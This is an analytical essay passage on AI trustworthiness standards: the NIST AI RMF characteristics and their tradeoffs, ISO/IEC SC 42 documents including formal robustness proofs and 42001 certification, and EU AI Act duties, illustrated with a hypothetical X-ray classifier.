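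NIST said that the new draft reflected a workshop and the comments on the March version, but its notes to reviewers don't explain this change. A likely reason is criticism in the comments. Mehdi Dadfarnia had listed several problems with the chapter, including how the draft linked its characteristics to the guiding principles. After the change, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) commended NIST for removing a "confusing split" and confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgment. NIST's final text likewise calls every characteristic socio-technical.

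The single list avoids the errors of the three classes, but it is less useful to a committee deciding where to start. It does not show that a laboratory can compute a false positive rate today but has no comparable number for accountability.

### What the seven characteristics mean

NIST published the final version on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two years ended. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness for systems in general, and another from ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management. For the rest, NIST mostly used its own earlier work, including its Privacy Framework, a guide to managing privacy risks.

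| Characteristic | Meaning in the AI RMF | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | ISO 9000:2015 for validation, TS 5723 for reliability |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment | TS 5723 |
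| Secure and resilient | The system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It withstands unexpected events, or degrades safely when it must | TS 5723, adapted, for resilience |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and accountability presupposes this | None named |
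| Explainable and interpretable | Someone can represent the mechanisms by which the system operates, and its output has a meaning in light of its purpose | NIST's 2021 reports |
| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices help to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation | NIST's Privacy Framework |
| Fair with harmful bias managed | The people responsible address harmful bias and discrimination out of concern for equality and equity | NIST's 2022 report on bias, for the types of bias |

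Accuracy and robustness come under "valid and reliable", with definitions from TS 5723. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. The definition of accuracy allows for cases like the chest X-ray, where a radiologist's reading may have to stand in for the truth, but it doesn't specify which radiologist's reading to use.

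NIST drew on TS 5723 to define accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience and safety. The first four are the same four that the March draft had called technical. The definitions therefore still reflect the old division, because engineers had agreed on international wording for those attributes and NIST could borrow it.

NIST adopted Broniatowski's 2021 distinction between explainability and interpretability, and added transparency to it. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why, including what the decision means to the user. For the X-ray program, a log of which version ran on which film would provide transparency.

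NIST narrowed its definition of safety between August and January. The second draft said that a system should not "cause physical or psychological harm". The final version omits this phrase, although NIST attributed both wordings to TS 5723. A chatbot that worsens a user's depression might still count as unsafe, but someone would now have to argue that "health" in the definition includes mental health.

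A reviewer at the consulting firm Avanade sent NIST a more basic objection to the August list, that some of its headings do not describe AI systems. A program can't take blame or pay a penalty, though a firm can be accountable for it. A laboratory therefore could never establish accountability by examining only the program. The reviewer also thought that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan. NIST kept both terms but added that accountability and transparency also relate to activities outside the system.

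The chapter defines most of what Congress asked for, but not verification or ethics. The March draft listed false positive and false negative rates, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but the final chapter mentions only the two error rates. It adds the sensible advice that accuracy measurements should come with details of the method and a realistic test set that represents expected use. It doesn't specify how large the test set should be, and it says only that a developer "may" report results separately for different groups.

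### What happened to the 2019 attributes

The 2019 definition and the AI RMF both have seven entries, but this is a coincidence. NIST's seven headings of 2023 contain twelve properties, or fourteen with accuracy and robustness:

| Attribute | Place in the 2019 plan | Place in the AI RMF, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Definition | Under "valid and reliable" | Merged |
| Reliability | Definition | "Valid and reliable" | Joined with validity |
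| Robustness | Research task only | Under "valid and reliable" | Added, without its own heading |
| Safety | Definition | "Safe" | Kept |
| Security | Definition | "Secure and resilient" | Merged |
| Resiliency | Definition | "Secure and resilient" | Merged and renamed |
| Explainability | Definition | "Explainable and interpretable" | Joined with interpretability |
| Objectivity | Definition | None | Dropped; fairness is probably closest |
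| Accountability | Text box | "Accountable and transparent" | Added |
| Transparency | Not on the lists | "Accountable and transparent" | Added |
| Privacy | Table of non-technical standards | "Privacy-enhanced" | Added |
| Bias and fairness | Brief mentions | "Fair with harmful bias managed" | Added |

Objectivity was the only one of the seven 2019 attributes to disappear. If NIST had meant objectivity to cover bias, it now had a clearer term for that, which Congress had also used. Accuracy lost its own heading because NIST came to treat it as one of the things that contribute to validity. This was an improvement, since an accuracy score of 95% shows little until someone compares it with what the program is for.

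The additions brought NIST's list closer to those of other bodies. In a table in the August draft, NIST matched its seven characteristics to the OECD principles, the European Union's proposed AI Act and a US executive order on the government's own use of AI. It found counterparts in nearly every case, though no European one for "explainable and interpretable". The table leaves out the OECD's inclusive growth and the European expert group's environmental well-being. The AI RMF covers people's rights much better than the 2019 definition did, but not the wider effects of AI on society that the OECD and the expert group include.

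### Why "valid and reliable" is the base

In the final version's diagram of the seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others. NIST explains in the caption that it is necessary for trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them.

The program that calls every chest X-ray clear shows why validity has to come first. It would do well on privacy because it reveals nothing about the patients in its training data, on security because an attacker can't change its answer by altering a film, and on explainability because anyone can understand how it works. It would also do well on several measures of fairness, since it misses every case of pneumonia in every group and never raises a false alarm. But it is useless to the hospital, which wants a program that finds pneumonia. Its accuracy of 95% doesn't make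 it valid, because validity depends on the intended use.

The base depends on some of the other characteristics, so a developer can't finish it first, though the diagram could suggest that order. A program isn't reliable if an attacker can corrupt its training data, and it isn't valid for a hospital's patients if it fails on a group that was rare in the data. NIST also notes that accuracy and robustness, which are both part of the base, can be in tension.

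ISO's definition of validation also relies on existing requirements for the intended use. The AI RMF doesn't supply any, so whether a system meets the necessary condition for trustworthiness depends on requirements that its developer or buyer must write.

### Three conflicts and no rule for settling them

The August draft said that tradeoffs are "always involved" but gave no examples. In the final version, NIST changed "always" to "usually" and named three conflicts:

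- making a system interpretable may make it harder to protect privacy;
- accurate predictions may come at the expense of interpretability;
- when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness.

The evidence for these is uneven. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment with the digit 8 clearly shows the third, and researchers had shown how explanations can reveal training data. The conflict between accuracy and interpretability is more doubtful, at least for tabular data, where Rudin had argued that simple models generally do as well as complicated ones. NIST said only that all three can happen in certain conditions.

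The chapter leaves out the best-established conflict, which is between different measures of fairness. The Bipartisan Policy Center had told NIST in its response to the 2021 request for information that many fairness metrics can be mutually exclusive, and had asked for guidelines on which to use for a given context and level of risk. NIST wrote instead that fairness is hard to define because perceptions differ among cultures and applications. That is true, but two people from the same culture, looking at the same X-ray program, would still have to choose between equal error rates across groups and flags that are equally reliable for each group.

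NIST says that analysis can reveal a tradeoff and its extent but not how to resolve it. The resolution depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and organisations should decide in a transparent and justifiable way. An example in the October 2021 paper shows why values matter. Checking whether a program is fair often requires data that some people consider private, such as their race, so ensuring fairness may mean violating privacy.

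### Three programs and three rules

NIST stops there, but an organisation that has to buy a program needs a rule for choosing. Suppose that a hospital is comparing three X-ray programs and has managed to score each from 0 to 1 on accuracy, privacy and explanation. The scores are invented:

| Program | Accuracy | Privacy | Explanation | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
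|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.860 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.777 | 0.849 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.820 |

The hospital's choice depends on the rule it applies to the same measurements. With equal weights, it buys C. If it gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, it buys A. If it requires at least 0.7 for privacy and then picks the most accurate program left, it buys B.

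Weights let a strength in one attribute make up for a weakness in another. Let *w* be the weight on accuracy, with the rest divided equally between privacy and explanation. The scores are then

- A: 0.500 + 0.450*w*
- B: 0.725 + 0.155*w*
- C: 0.900 − 0.100*w*

C wins when *w* is below about 0.69, B wins when it is between about 0.69 and 0.76, and A wins when it is higher. A manager who already preferred one of the programs could find reasonable-looking weights to support it. The hospital would do better to choose the weights before it sees the scores.

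Weights also imply a rate of exchange between characteristics, which people may not notice. On 10,000 films, A would make 500 mistakes and C would make 2,000, so by choosing C the hospital accepts 1,500 more mistakes in return for better privacy and explanations. It may have good reasons, but few doctors would regard this exchange as neutral, even though "equal weights" sounds neutral. The rate also depends on how each characteristic is scored. A gain of 0.1 in accuracy is ten more correct readings per hundred films, but what a gain of 0.1 in explanation means depends on how the score's designer defined it.

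A floor is a threshold that no other strength can make up for. It suits attributes that people have a right to, and a standard could include it because it has the form of a requirement. But floors produce abrupt changes. If the privacy floor rises from 0.75 to 0.76, B no longer qualifies and the hospital has to buy C, even though a difference of 0.01 may be smaller than the test's uncertainty. Floors can also exclude every program. No program here reaches both 0.85 for accuracy and 0.80 for privacy, so a hospital that required both would have to wait for a better program or do without. In the March draft, NIST recognised that the question is sometimes whether anyone should build or deploy a system at all.

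Some programs can be compared without weights or floors. One program "Pareto dominates" another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. None of the three programs dominates another, but suppose a fourth, D, scores 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65. B beats D on all three attributes, so the hospital can reject D however much it values privacy. The attributes don't need a common scale, because only the order of the scores within each attribute matters.

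Pareto comparison becomes less useful as the list of attributes grows. If the scores on *k* attributes were unrelated and never tied, the probability that one of two programs would dominate the other would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 25% for three attributes and about 1.6% for seven. Real scores are often related, so the actual probabilities will differ, but a buyer who considers all seven characteristics should expect to be left with several programs and to have to decide which characteristics matter more.

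### Is trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristic?

NIST does offer something close to a rule. In the final version, NIST wrote that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", replacing the August draft's remark that it is greater than the sum of its parts. Taken literally, this means scoring a system by its lowest score:

trustworthiness = min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>)

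The lowest scores are 0.40 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.80 for C, so the hospital would buy C. A medical system with no accountability lost very little in Stanton and Jensen's trust model, but it would score zero under the minimum rule. Security can't make up for unfairness under this rule, which fits NIST's view that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable.

But according to the sentence just before it, the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and some matter more than others in a given situation. The two statements are compatible only if the minimum covers just the characteristics that apply, and somebody has to decide which those are. If the hospital decides that privacy doesn't matter because the program will run on its own computers, A's lowest score rises from 0.40 to 0.60 without any change to the program. Dropping a characteristic can never lower the minimum, so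 a developer has an incentive to argue that its product's weakest one doesn't apply.

Judging a system only by its weakest characteristic gives a poor explanation the same weight as poor accuracy, which contradicts the statement that some characteristics matter more than others. An organisation could instead set a separate threshold for each characteristic, higher for the more important ones, and count a system as trustworthy only if it meets them all. The slogan therefore works best as an argument for such thresholds, which the AI RMF leaves its users to set.

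### Recording the reasons for a choice

Since no rule is right for everyone, an organisation can at least record which one it used and why. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, takes this approach in its guidance on AI and data protection. It advises organisations to identify tradeoffs when they design or buy a system, look for technical ways to reduce them, make clear who is accountable for the final decision, and review that decision regularly. This advice is more specific than NIST's "transparent and appropriately justifiable", and the office can investigate organisations that break the underlying law.

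In a useful record, the hospital would list the three programs and their scores, explain its privacy floor of 0.7, and admit that B will make 700 more mistakes than A on 10,000 films. A patient group could then object to the floor, which it couldn't do if the hospital had only announced that B was the most trustworthy program. NIST similarly recommends that a broad set of interested parties inform decisions to deploy a system.

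Documentation is a process requirement, though. An auditor can check that the record exists, that someone with authority signed it and that the hospital applied its own rule. Another hospital could write an equally careful record in favour of A and also pass.

### Who should set the thresholds?

The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in her 2023 essay *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* that the people who write AI standards make value choices under political and economic constraints. In her view, the standards are therefore neither neutral nor objective, though they appeal partly because they seem to be both. She drew her examples from the European Union, China and the United States.

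The AI RMF is open to this criticism in two ways. Because it sets no thresholds, it leaves the value choices to whoever uses it, often the company that profits from the system. NIST also made some value choices in its wording without presenting them as such. It removed psychological harm from the definition of safety. It also added a passage to the final version saying that measures to increase transparency should take into account the resources they require and the need to protect proprietary information. This gives companies a reason to disclose less.

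NIST acknowledged part of the problem. The March draft states that there is "no objective standard for ethical values". The final version says that people should use judgment in choosing metrics and thresholds, where the August draft had said they "must".

NIST replies that risk thresholds depend on context. Its *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the AI RMF, which NIST is now revising, as voluntary, "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic". In the March draft, NIST had left risk thresholds to system owners, organisations, industries, communities and regulators, and said that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system. UC Berkeley agreed that the acceptable level of risk depends on context, but urged NIST to keep the August draft's advice to stop development where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

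The reply is convincing about numbers, because no single error rate suits both a music recommender and a program that reads X-rays, and Congress had asked for a voluntary document covering all sectors. But NIST also admitted in both drafts that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Many of the cases where an organisation most needs help could be of this kind.

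NIST could have gone further without choosing any numbers itself, by asking each organisation to name a metric and a threshold for every characteristic that applies, and to justify leaving out the others, before testing. The second half of the AI RMF sets out activities for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and NIST says organisations may select among them (AGORA's archived copy, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). A company can therefore truthfully say it follows parts of the AI RMF without having set any thresholds.

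## What the international standards require

A company that uses the AI RMF has to get its thresholds from another source, and international standards are an obvious one. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes standards meant for any industry. In an appendix to its August 2019 plan, NIST listed three documents that SC 42 had published, all about big data: a vocabulary, a collection of use cases and a roadmap for further standards. The subcommittee's documents on trustworthiness, bias and the robustness of neural networks were still proposals.

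Two months later, SC 42 met in Tokyo and took up almost the same question as NIST's second recommendation. According to a history by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 asked working groups to study how to express "requirements and acceptance criteria" for AI systems as opposed to traditional ones. It also started ballots on two projects, about proving that neural networks are robust and measuring how well programs classify things, and set up a group to consider a management standard. ISO counted six published SC 42 standards in December 2020, with 22 more in development. By April 2026, the catalogue in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45.

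### What SC 42 has published

ISO and IEC technical reports (TRs) provide only information. Technical specifications (TSs) can contain requirements, but they cover subjects that are still developing or for which a committee can't yet agree on a full standard. International standards have the most formal status, though SC 42's 2023 standard on risk management consists entirely of guidance. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

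| Document | Published | Subject | What it provides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | May 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness | Definition and survey | Outside its scope |
| TR 24029-1 | March 2021 | Robustness of neural networks | Survey of methods | None |
| TR 24027 | 2021 | Bias | Ways to measure it | None |
| TS 4213 | 2022 | Classification performance | Ways to measure it | None |
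| 25059 | June 2023 | Quality model | Definitions | None |
| 24029-2 | August 2023 | Proving robustness | Method, with requirements for stating the property | Left to the user |
| 42001 | December 2023 | Management system | Requirements for an organisation | Left to the organisation |
| TR 5469 | January 2024 | Functional safety | Survey of risks and methods | None |
| TS 12791 | 2024 | Treating unwanted bias | Techniques for reducing it | None |
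| 42005 | 2025 | Impact assessment | Guidance | None |
| 42006 | 2025 | Bodies that certify to 42001 | Requirements for certifiers | None for AI systems |
| TS 6254 | September 2025 | Explainability | Approaches and when to use them | None |
| 12792 | 2025 | Transparency | List of information to disclose | None |
| TS 42119-2 | 2025 | Testing AI systems | Requirements and guidance for testers | None |

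For most of these documents, "none" means that the official scope statement mentions no threshold. A scope is only a summary, so the document itself could still set one. But a threshold would matter so much to suppliers and buyers that SC 42 would have had little reason to omit it from the scope.

### Definitions and methods without a pass mark

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", according to arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, an entry on a software quality reference site. ISO/IEC (2020) excluded levels of trustworthiness from the report's scope, even though the word "verifiable" suggests a test. The report covers six of the seven attributes in NIST's 2019 definition, all except objectivity, and adds others, including privacy and availability. A buyer could use it to learn how people assess these attributes, but not what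 level of each is enough.

SC 42 published separate documents on bias. TR 24027 describes ways to measure it, and TS 12791 describes ways to reduce it in programs that sort inputs into classes or predict numbers. A lender could use the first to measure bias and the second to reduce it, but would still have to decide how large a gap between groups to accept.

The closest document on accuracy is TS 4213, which specifies how to measure classification performance. Two laboratories that test the same X-ray program on the same films by an agreed method should get the same figures, but the method does not determine whether catching 90% of pneumonia cases is good enough.

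The quality model in 25059 adapts an older one written for ordinary software. It adds six properties and changes the definition of functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", as arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes it. One wrong result in a payroll program is a defect, but a program that reads X-rays will always get some films wrong, so a definition that allowed no errors would exclude it. The new definition allows errors but sets no limit on them. ISO/IEC (2023) offers the model partly as a checklist for finding gaps in quality requirements. A hospital might notice, for instance, that it had forgotten to ask whether doctors can control the program. SC 42 is already revising the model, and a draft second edition was out for comment in June 2026.

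SC 42 took about five years to produce its specification on explainability. It agreed to start a ballot on "objectives and methods" in October 2020 and published TS 6254, now titled "objectives and approaches", in September 2025. The specification helps people match an approach to what a given audience needs. This fits Phillips and colleagues' finding that a radiologist and a patient need different explanations, but the specification does not provide a test of whether either of them got a good one.

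The transparency standard, 12792, is easier to turn into a check. It sets out the kinds of information about an AI system that different people may need. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to state where the films used to train the system came from, and anyone could see whether the supplier had done so. The statement could still be wrong or useless to the hospital.

### Safety, where thresholds already exist

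Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as stopping a robot arm when someone steps in front of it. Unlike most of the other attributes, it had numerical limits long before SC 42 existed. IEC 61508, the main general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety levels. At the second-lowest, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

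Testing alone could hardly show that a neural network meets this limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours, a tester would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which is more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of conventional hardware from the known failure rates of its components. A neural network has no such components, because its mistakes come from what it has learned rather than from parts wearing out.

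TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Conventional safety functions avoid much of the measurement problem. If a laser scanner cuts the power whenever a person comes within a metre of a robot, engineers can assess the scanner by the usual rules, whatever the neural network does. This doesn't work for a program that reads X-rays, because no simple device can detect when the program has missed a case of pneumonia.

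SC 42 plans to go beyond the report. In May 2024, it registered a new project, TS 22440-1, whose title includes the word "Requirements". Progress on the series has been slow. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026, six years after SC 42 approved the project that became TR 5469.

### How to prove that a network is robust

Robustness is the attribute for which SC 42's published work comes closest to pass or fail. In 24029-2, ISO/IEC (2023) set out how to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Suppose a hospital doesn't want the X-ray program to change its answer because of a little noise in the image. For a film *x*, it could state the property as follows:

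for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*, class(*x′*) = class(*x*)

Here *d* measures the distance between two films, and *ε* is the largest change the hospital wants the program to withstand. ISO/IEC calls this kind of property "stability", and calls it "local" when it concerns changes to one input. Its example is a photograph of a car that the network must still classify as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

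A laboratory can't establish such a property by testing altered films. A film with only 100 pixels, each of which could take three values, would have about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> versions to test. A formal method covers all of them at once. The engineer writes the network as a mathematical function, states the property, and runs software that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

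A very small network shows how all three can arise. It looks at the brightness of two spots on a film, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)
- score = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5

The network flags pneumonia if the score is above zero. For a film with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.4, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 1.0, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the network flags pneumonia. The question is whether it would still do so after any change of up to *ε* in each spot.

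One technique, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with ranges and carries them through the network. If *ε* is 0.05, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.9 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.1, which proves that the answer can't change. If *ε* is 0.1, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.8 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.4, which shows only that the score is at least −0.1, so the result is inconclusive. The calculation is too pessimistic because the lowest *h*<sub>1</sub> needs a dark first spot and the highest *h*<sub>2</sub> needs a bright one, and no film has both.

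A solver avoids this by looking for an actual film within the allowed distance that the network wouldn't flag. If *ε* is 0.1, *x*<sub>1</sub> never falls below *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the score simplifies to 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5. Since *x*<sub>2</sub> is at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.1, and no such film exists. If *ε* is 0.2, the solver can find such a film with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, which has a score of −0.1.

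| Largest change, *ε* | Ranges | Solver |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.05 | proof | proof |
| 0.10 | inconclusive | proof |
| 0.20 | inconclusive | counterexample |

An engineer can also ask how large a change the network withstands, instead of fixing *ε* first. For this film, it withstands any change below 0.15.

The solver gives better answers but needs more computation. Each "max" in the network either passes its value on or returns zero, and a solver may have to consider both possibilities. If both are possible for 50 units, there are up to 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a million billion. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without checking each one, but modern networks have far more than 50 units. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be difficult to apply to large networks and describes their use on neural networks as an active field of research.

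### What the user still has to choose

Even with the proofs, the hospital must decide how large *ε* should be, how to measure distance, which films to cover and what share of them must pass.

The distance measure matters as much as *ε*. Suppose a film has a million pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If *d* is the largest change at any pixel, an *ε* of 0.01 lets every pixel change by 0.01. If *d* is the straight-line distance, an *ε* of 0.5 lets one pixel change by 0.5, or all of them by 0.0005. Neither measure suits slight movement of the patient between two scans, which ISO/IEC gives as an example of natural variation. Shifting the whole image by a few pixels can greatly change many pixel values, although a radiologist would see the same lungs. The hospital would need to state a separate property for movement, as ISO/IEC's example does for rotation.

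Suppose that the hospital chooses the largest change at any pixel and runs a solver on 1,000 films that the program reads correctly. The results in this table are invented:

| *ε* | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Inconclusive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.005 | 940 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.010 | 810 | 110 | 80 |
| 0.020 | 520 | 300 | 180 |

If the hospital requires 85% of the films to be stable, the program passes at 0.005 and fails at 0.020. At 0.010, the result depends on how the hospital counts the 80 inconclusive films. Treating them as failures gives 81%, and the program fails. Leaving them out gives 810 out of 920, or 88%, and it passes. A faster solver might settle some of those films and change the result without any change to the program. Each proof is certain for its own film, but the 81% is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

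ISO/IEC lets the user choose these values but requires the user to state some of the choices. A stability criterion "shall" define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property expected. Networks compared using such a criterion must perform the same task, and the criterion must cover the same inputs and prove the same objective for each. An assessor could therefore reject a supplier's report that claimed a network was "94% robust" without specifying what it was robust against. But ISO/IEC's rules on stability set no minimum, so the assessor could not reject a network for being stable on only 52% of films.

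A program can also be perfectly stable and still give wrong answers, as the one that calls every film clear does. ISO/IEC notes that a stability criterion relies on knowing the expected output beforehand, so someone has to establish separately that the answer is correct.

A useful program can't be stable around every possible film. If a film that the program flags is changed into one that it doesn't flag, in steps smaller than *ε*, the answer must change at some step, and the program isn't stable there. A property that covers all inputs therefore needs a different form. ISO/IEC mentions systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, where each input has a clear meaning, such as distance or speed. An engineer could require such a system never to advise "no action" when another aircraft is close and approaching, and formal methods might prove that the system meets this requirement for every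 combination of distances and speeds in a stated range.

SC 42 has also prepared part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, which estimate robustness from samples instead of proving it. That should make larger networks easier to assess, but with less certainty. In June 2026, part 3 was a final draft awaiting approval.

### What a certificate to 42001 covers

Of the SC 42 standards, 42001 leads most directly to a certificate. It is a process standard that applies to organisations, and it sets requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. An organisation has to assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people, set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds wrong. An annex lists controls, which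 an organisation may leave out if it can justify doing so.

Outside firms issue the certificates, not ISO. According to iTeh Standards, 42006 adds requirements for these firms on top of the general rules for certifying management systems. Under the general rules, a certificate lasts three years and auditors return at least once a year. The extra requirements are meant to support auditors' competence and consistency, and to give customers confidence in how firms grant certificates. They make it more likely that a certified organisation actually runs the process, but they don't add a test of its AI systems.

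For example, a buyer might compare two hypothetical suppliers of programs that detect pneumonia on X-rays. The first supplier aims to miss at most 5% of cases. Its program misses 6% in use, so the supplier records the shortfall, investigates and plans a correction. The second supplier aims to miss at most 30% and meets that objective because its program misses 25%. Both suppliers can hold a certificate, even though the first program misses 60 of every 1,000 pneumonia cases and the second misses 250.

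A good auditor would ask the second supplier how it arrived at 30% and whether that figure fits the supplier's own assessment of the harm. But 42001 sets no figure that the supplier must meet, and the supplier could answer with a well-documented argument that its program is only a second check after a radiologist. The organisation also defines what its management system covers, so a certificate may apply to one division and not to the product a hospital wants to buy.

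### Should 42001 have set levels?

The first argument for leaving levels out, as with the AI RMF, is that the standard applies widely, to any organisation that provides or uses AI. SC 42 can also leave numbers to committees that know a particular field. Its official task includes guiding other ISO and IEC committees, and ISO lists committees for medical equipment, robotics and machine safety among its partners. A medical committee is much better placed than SC 42 to decide what share of pneumonia cases a program may miss.

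Speed is another reason. SC 42 launched its explainability project in October 2020, so a threshold based on the best systems of that time would have been five years old on publication. A management system can respond faster. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the program's errors increase, an organisation that monitors its results should notice within weeks, whereas a certificate from an earlier laboratory test would still show the old result.

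These are good reasons not to set a single threshold for every use in 42001, but they don't justify leaving buyers without any threshold. The concern that thresholds will go out of date applies mainly to those based on what current technology can do. A threshold based on harm needn't go out of date, because a missed case of pneumonia is equally dangerous to the patient whichever model is used.

The 2019 plan favoured performance-based standards, and 42001 clearly departs from that preference. The standard may still improve AI systems indirectly. To test this, researchers could compare the error rates of similar products from certified and uncertified suppliers. The certificate isn't evidence either way, and a buyer could easily mistake "certified to the international AI standard" for a statement about the product.

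SC 42 could reduce that risk without setting any levels by having certificates list each system they cover, with the supplier's own threshold and latest test result. A hospital comparing the two suppliers would then see both the 5% and 30% objectives. Until certificates include this information, the hospital can ask for it in the contract.

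## European law as a test of whether the attributes can be standardised

A hospital that buys from a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to negotiate its own limit on missed cases. The European Union went further in 2024 by making several attributes compulsory in its AI Act. Lawmakers wrote the duties in general terms and left the detail to standards, so European standards committees had to write provisions on subjects that NIST had said in 2019 still needed research.

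The duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and would usually include a program that reads X-rays.

### Duties without figures

*Article 15*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lives. The Act gives no figure for any of the three. Instead, providers (the companies that put a system on the market) must declare its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds in its summary that cybersecurity measures should cover poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and breaches of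 confidentiality, which are much the same attacks as those in NIST's taxonomy.

A declared figure can be true and still be misleading. Suppose a supplier tests its X-ray program on 10,000 films, half of which show pneumonia. The program catches 90% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other films. That gives 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so the supplier can declare that 95% of its flags are correct. In a hospital where 5% of films show pneumonia, the same program would raise 450 correct flags and 475 false ones per 10,000 films, so fewer than half its flags would be correct. A standard that fixed the metric and the make-up of the test set would prevent this, even if it set no minimum score.

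Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit its purpose. Under Article 8, they must consider both the intended purpose and the state of the art, which can imply different thresholds. Yang and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model, which still failed on about half the attacked images, may have been near the best available in 2020, but it would be unsuitable for a task where attacks are likely and mistakes are dangerous. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine learning research to examine such difficulties in applying Article 15.

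Three more articles concern what people can learn about a system and do about it:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, with instructions that describe its capabilities and limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it.

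Logging is the easiest of these to turn into a pass or fail test, because an inspector can check whether the records exist and contain the required entries. A stop button is also easy to inspect. But Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Only an experiment with real overseers could show whether they notice when the program is wrong.

Bias appears mainly in Article 10, on data. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article does not specify how to measure bias or how much may remain.

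### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way has to work out what "appropriate" means and persuade the authorities that it is right.

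The Commission formally requests standards, which the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, then write. The Commission reviews each finished text and decides whether to cite it. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". They interviewed 23 organisations, including the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and paid particular attention to how start-ups and smaller firms would cope.

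CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, and it amended the request in 2025. The committee's main documents cover them as follows:

| Subject requested | Article | Main document | State in October 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
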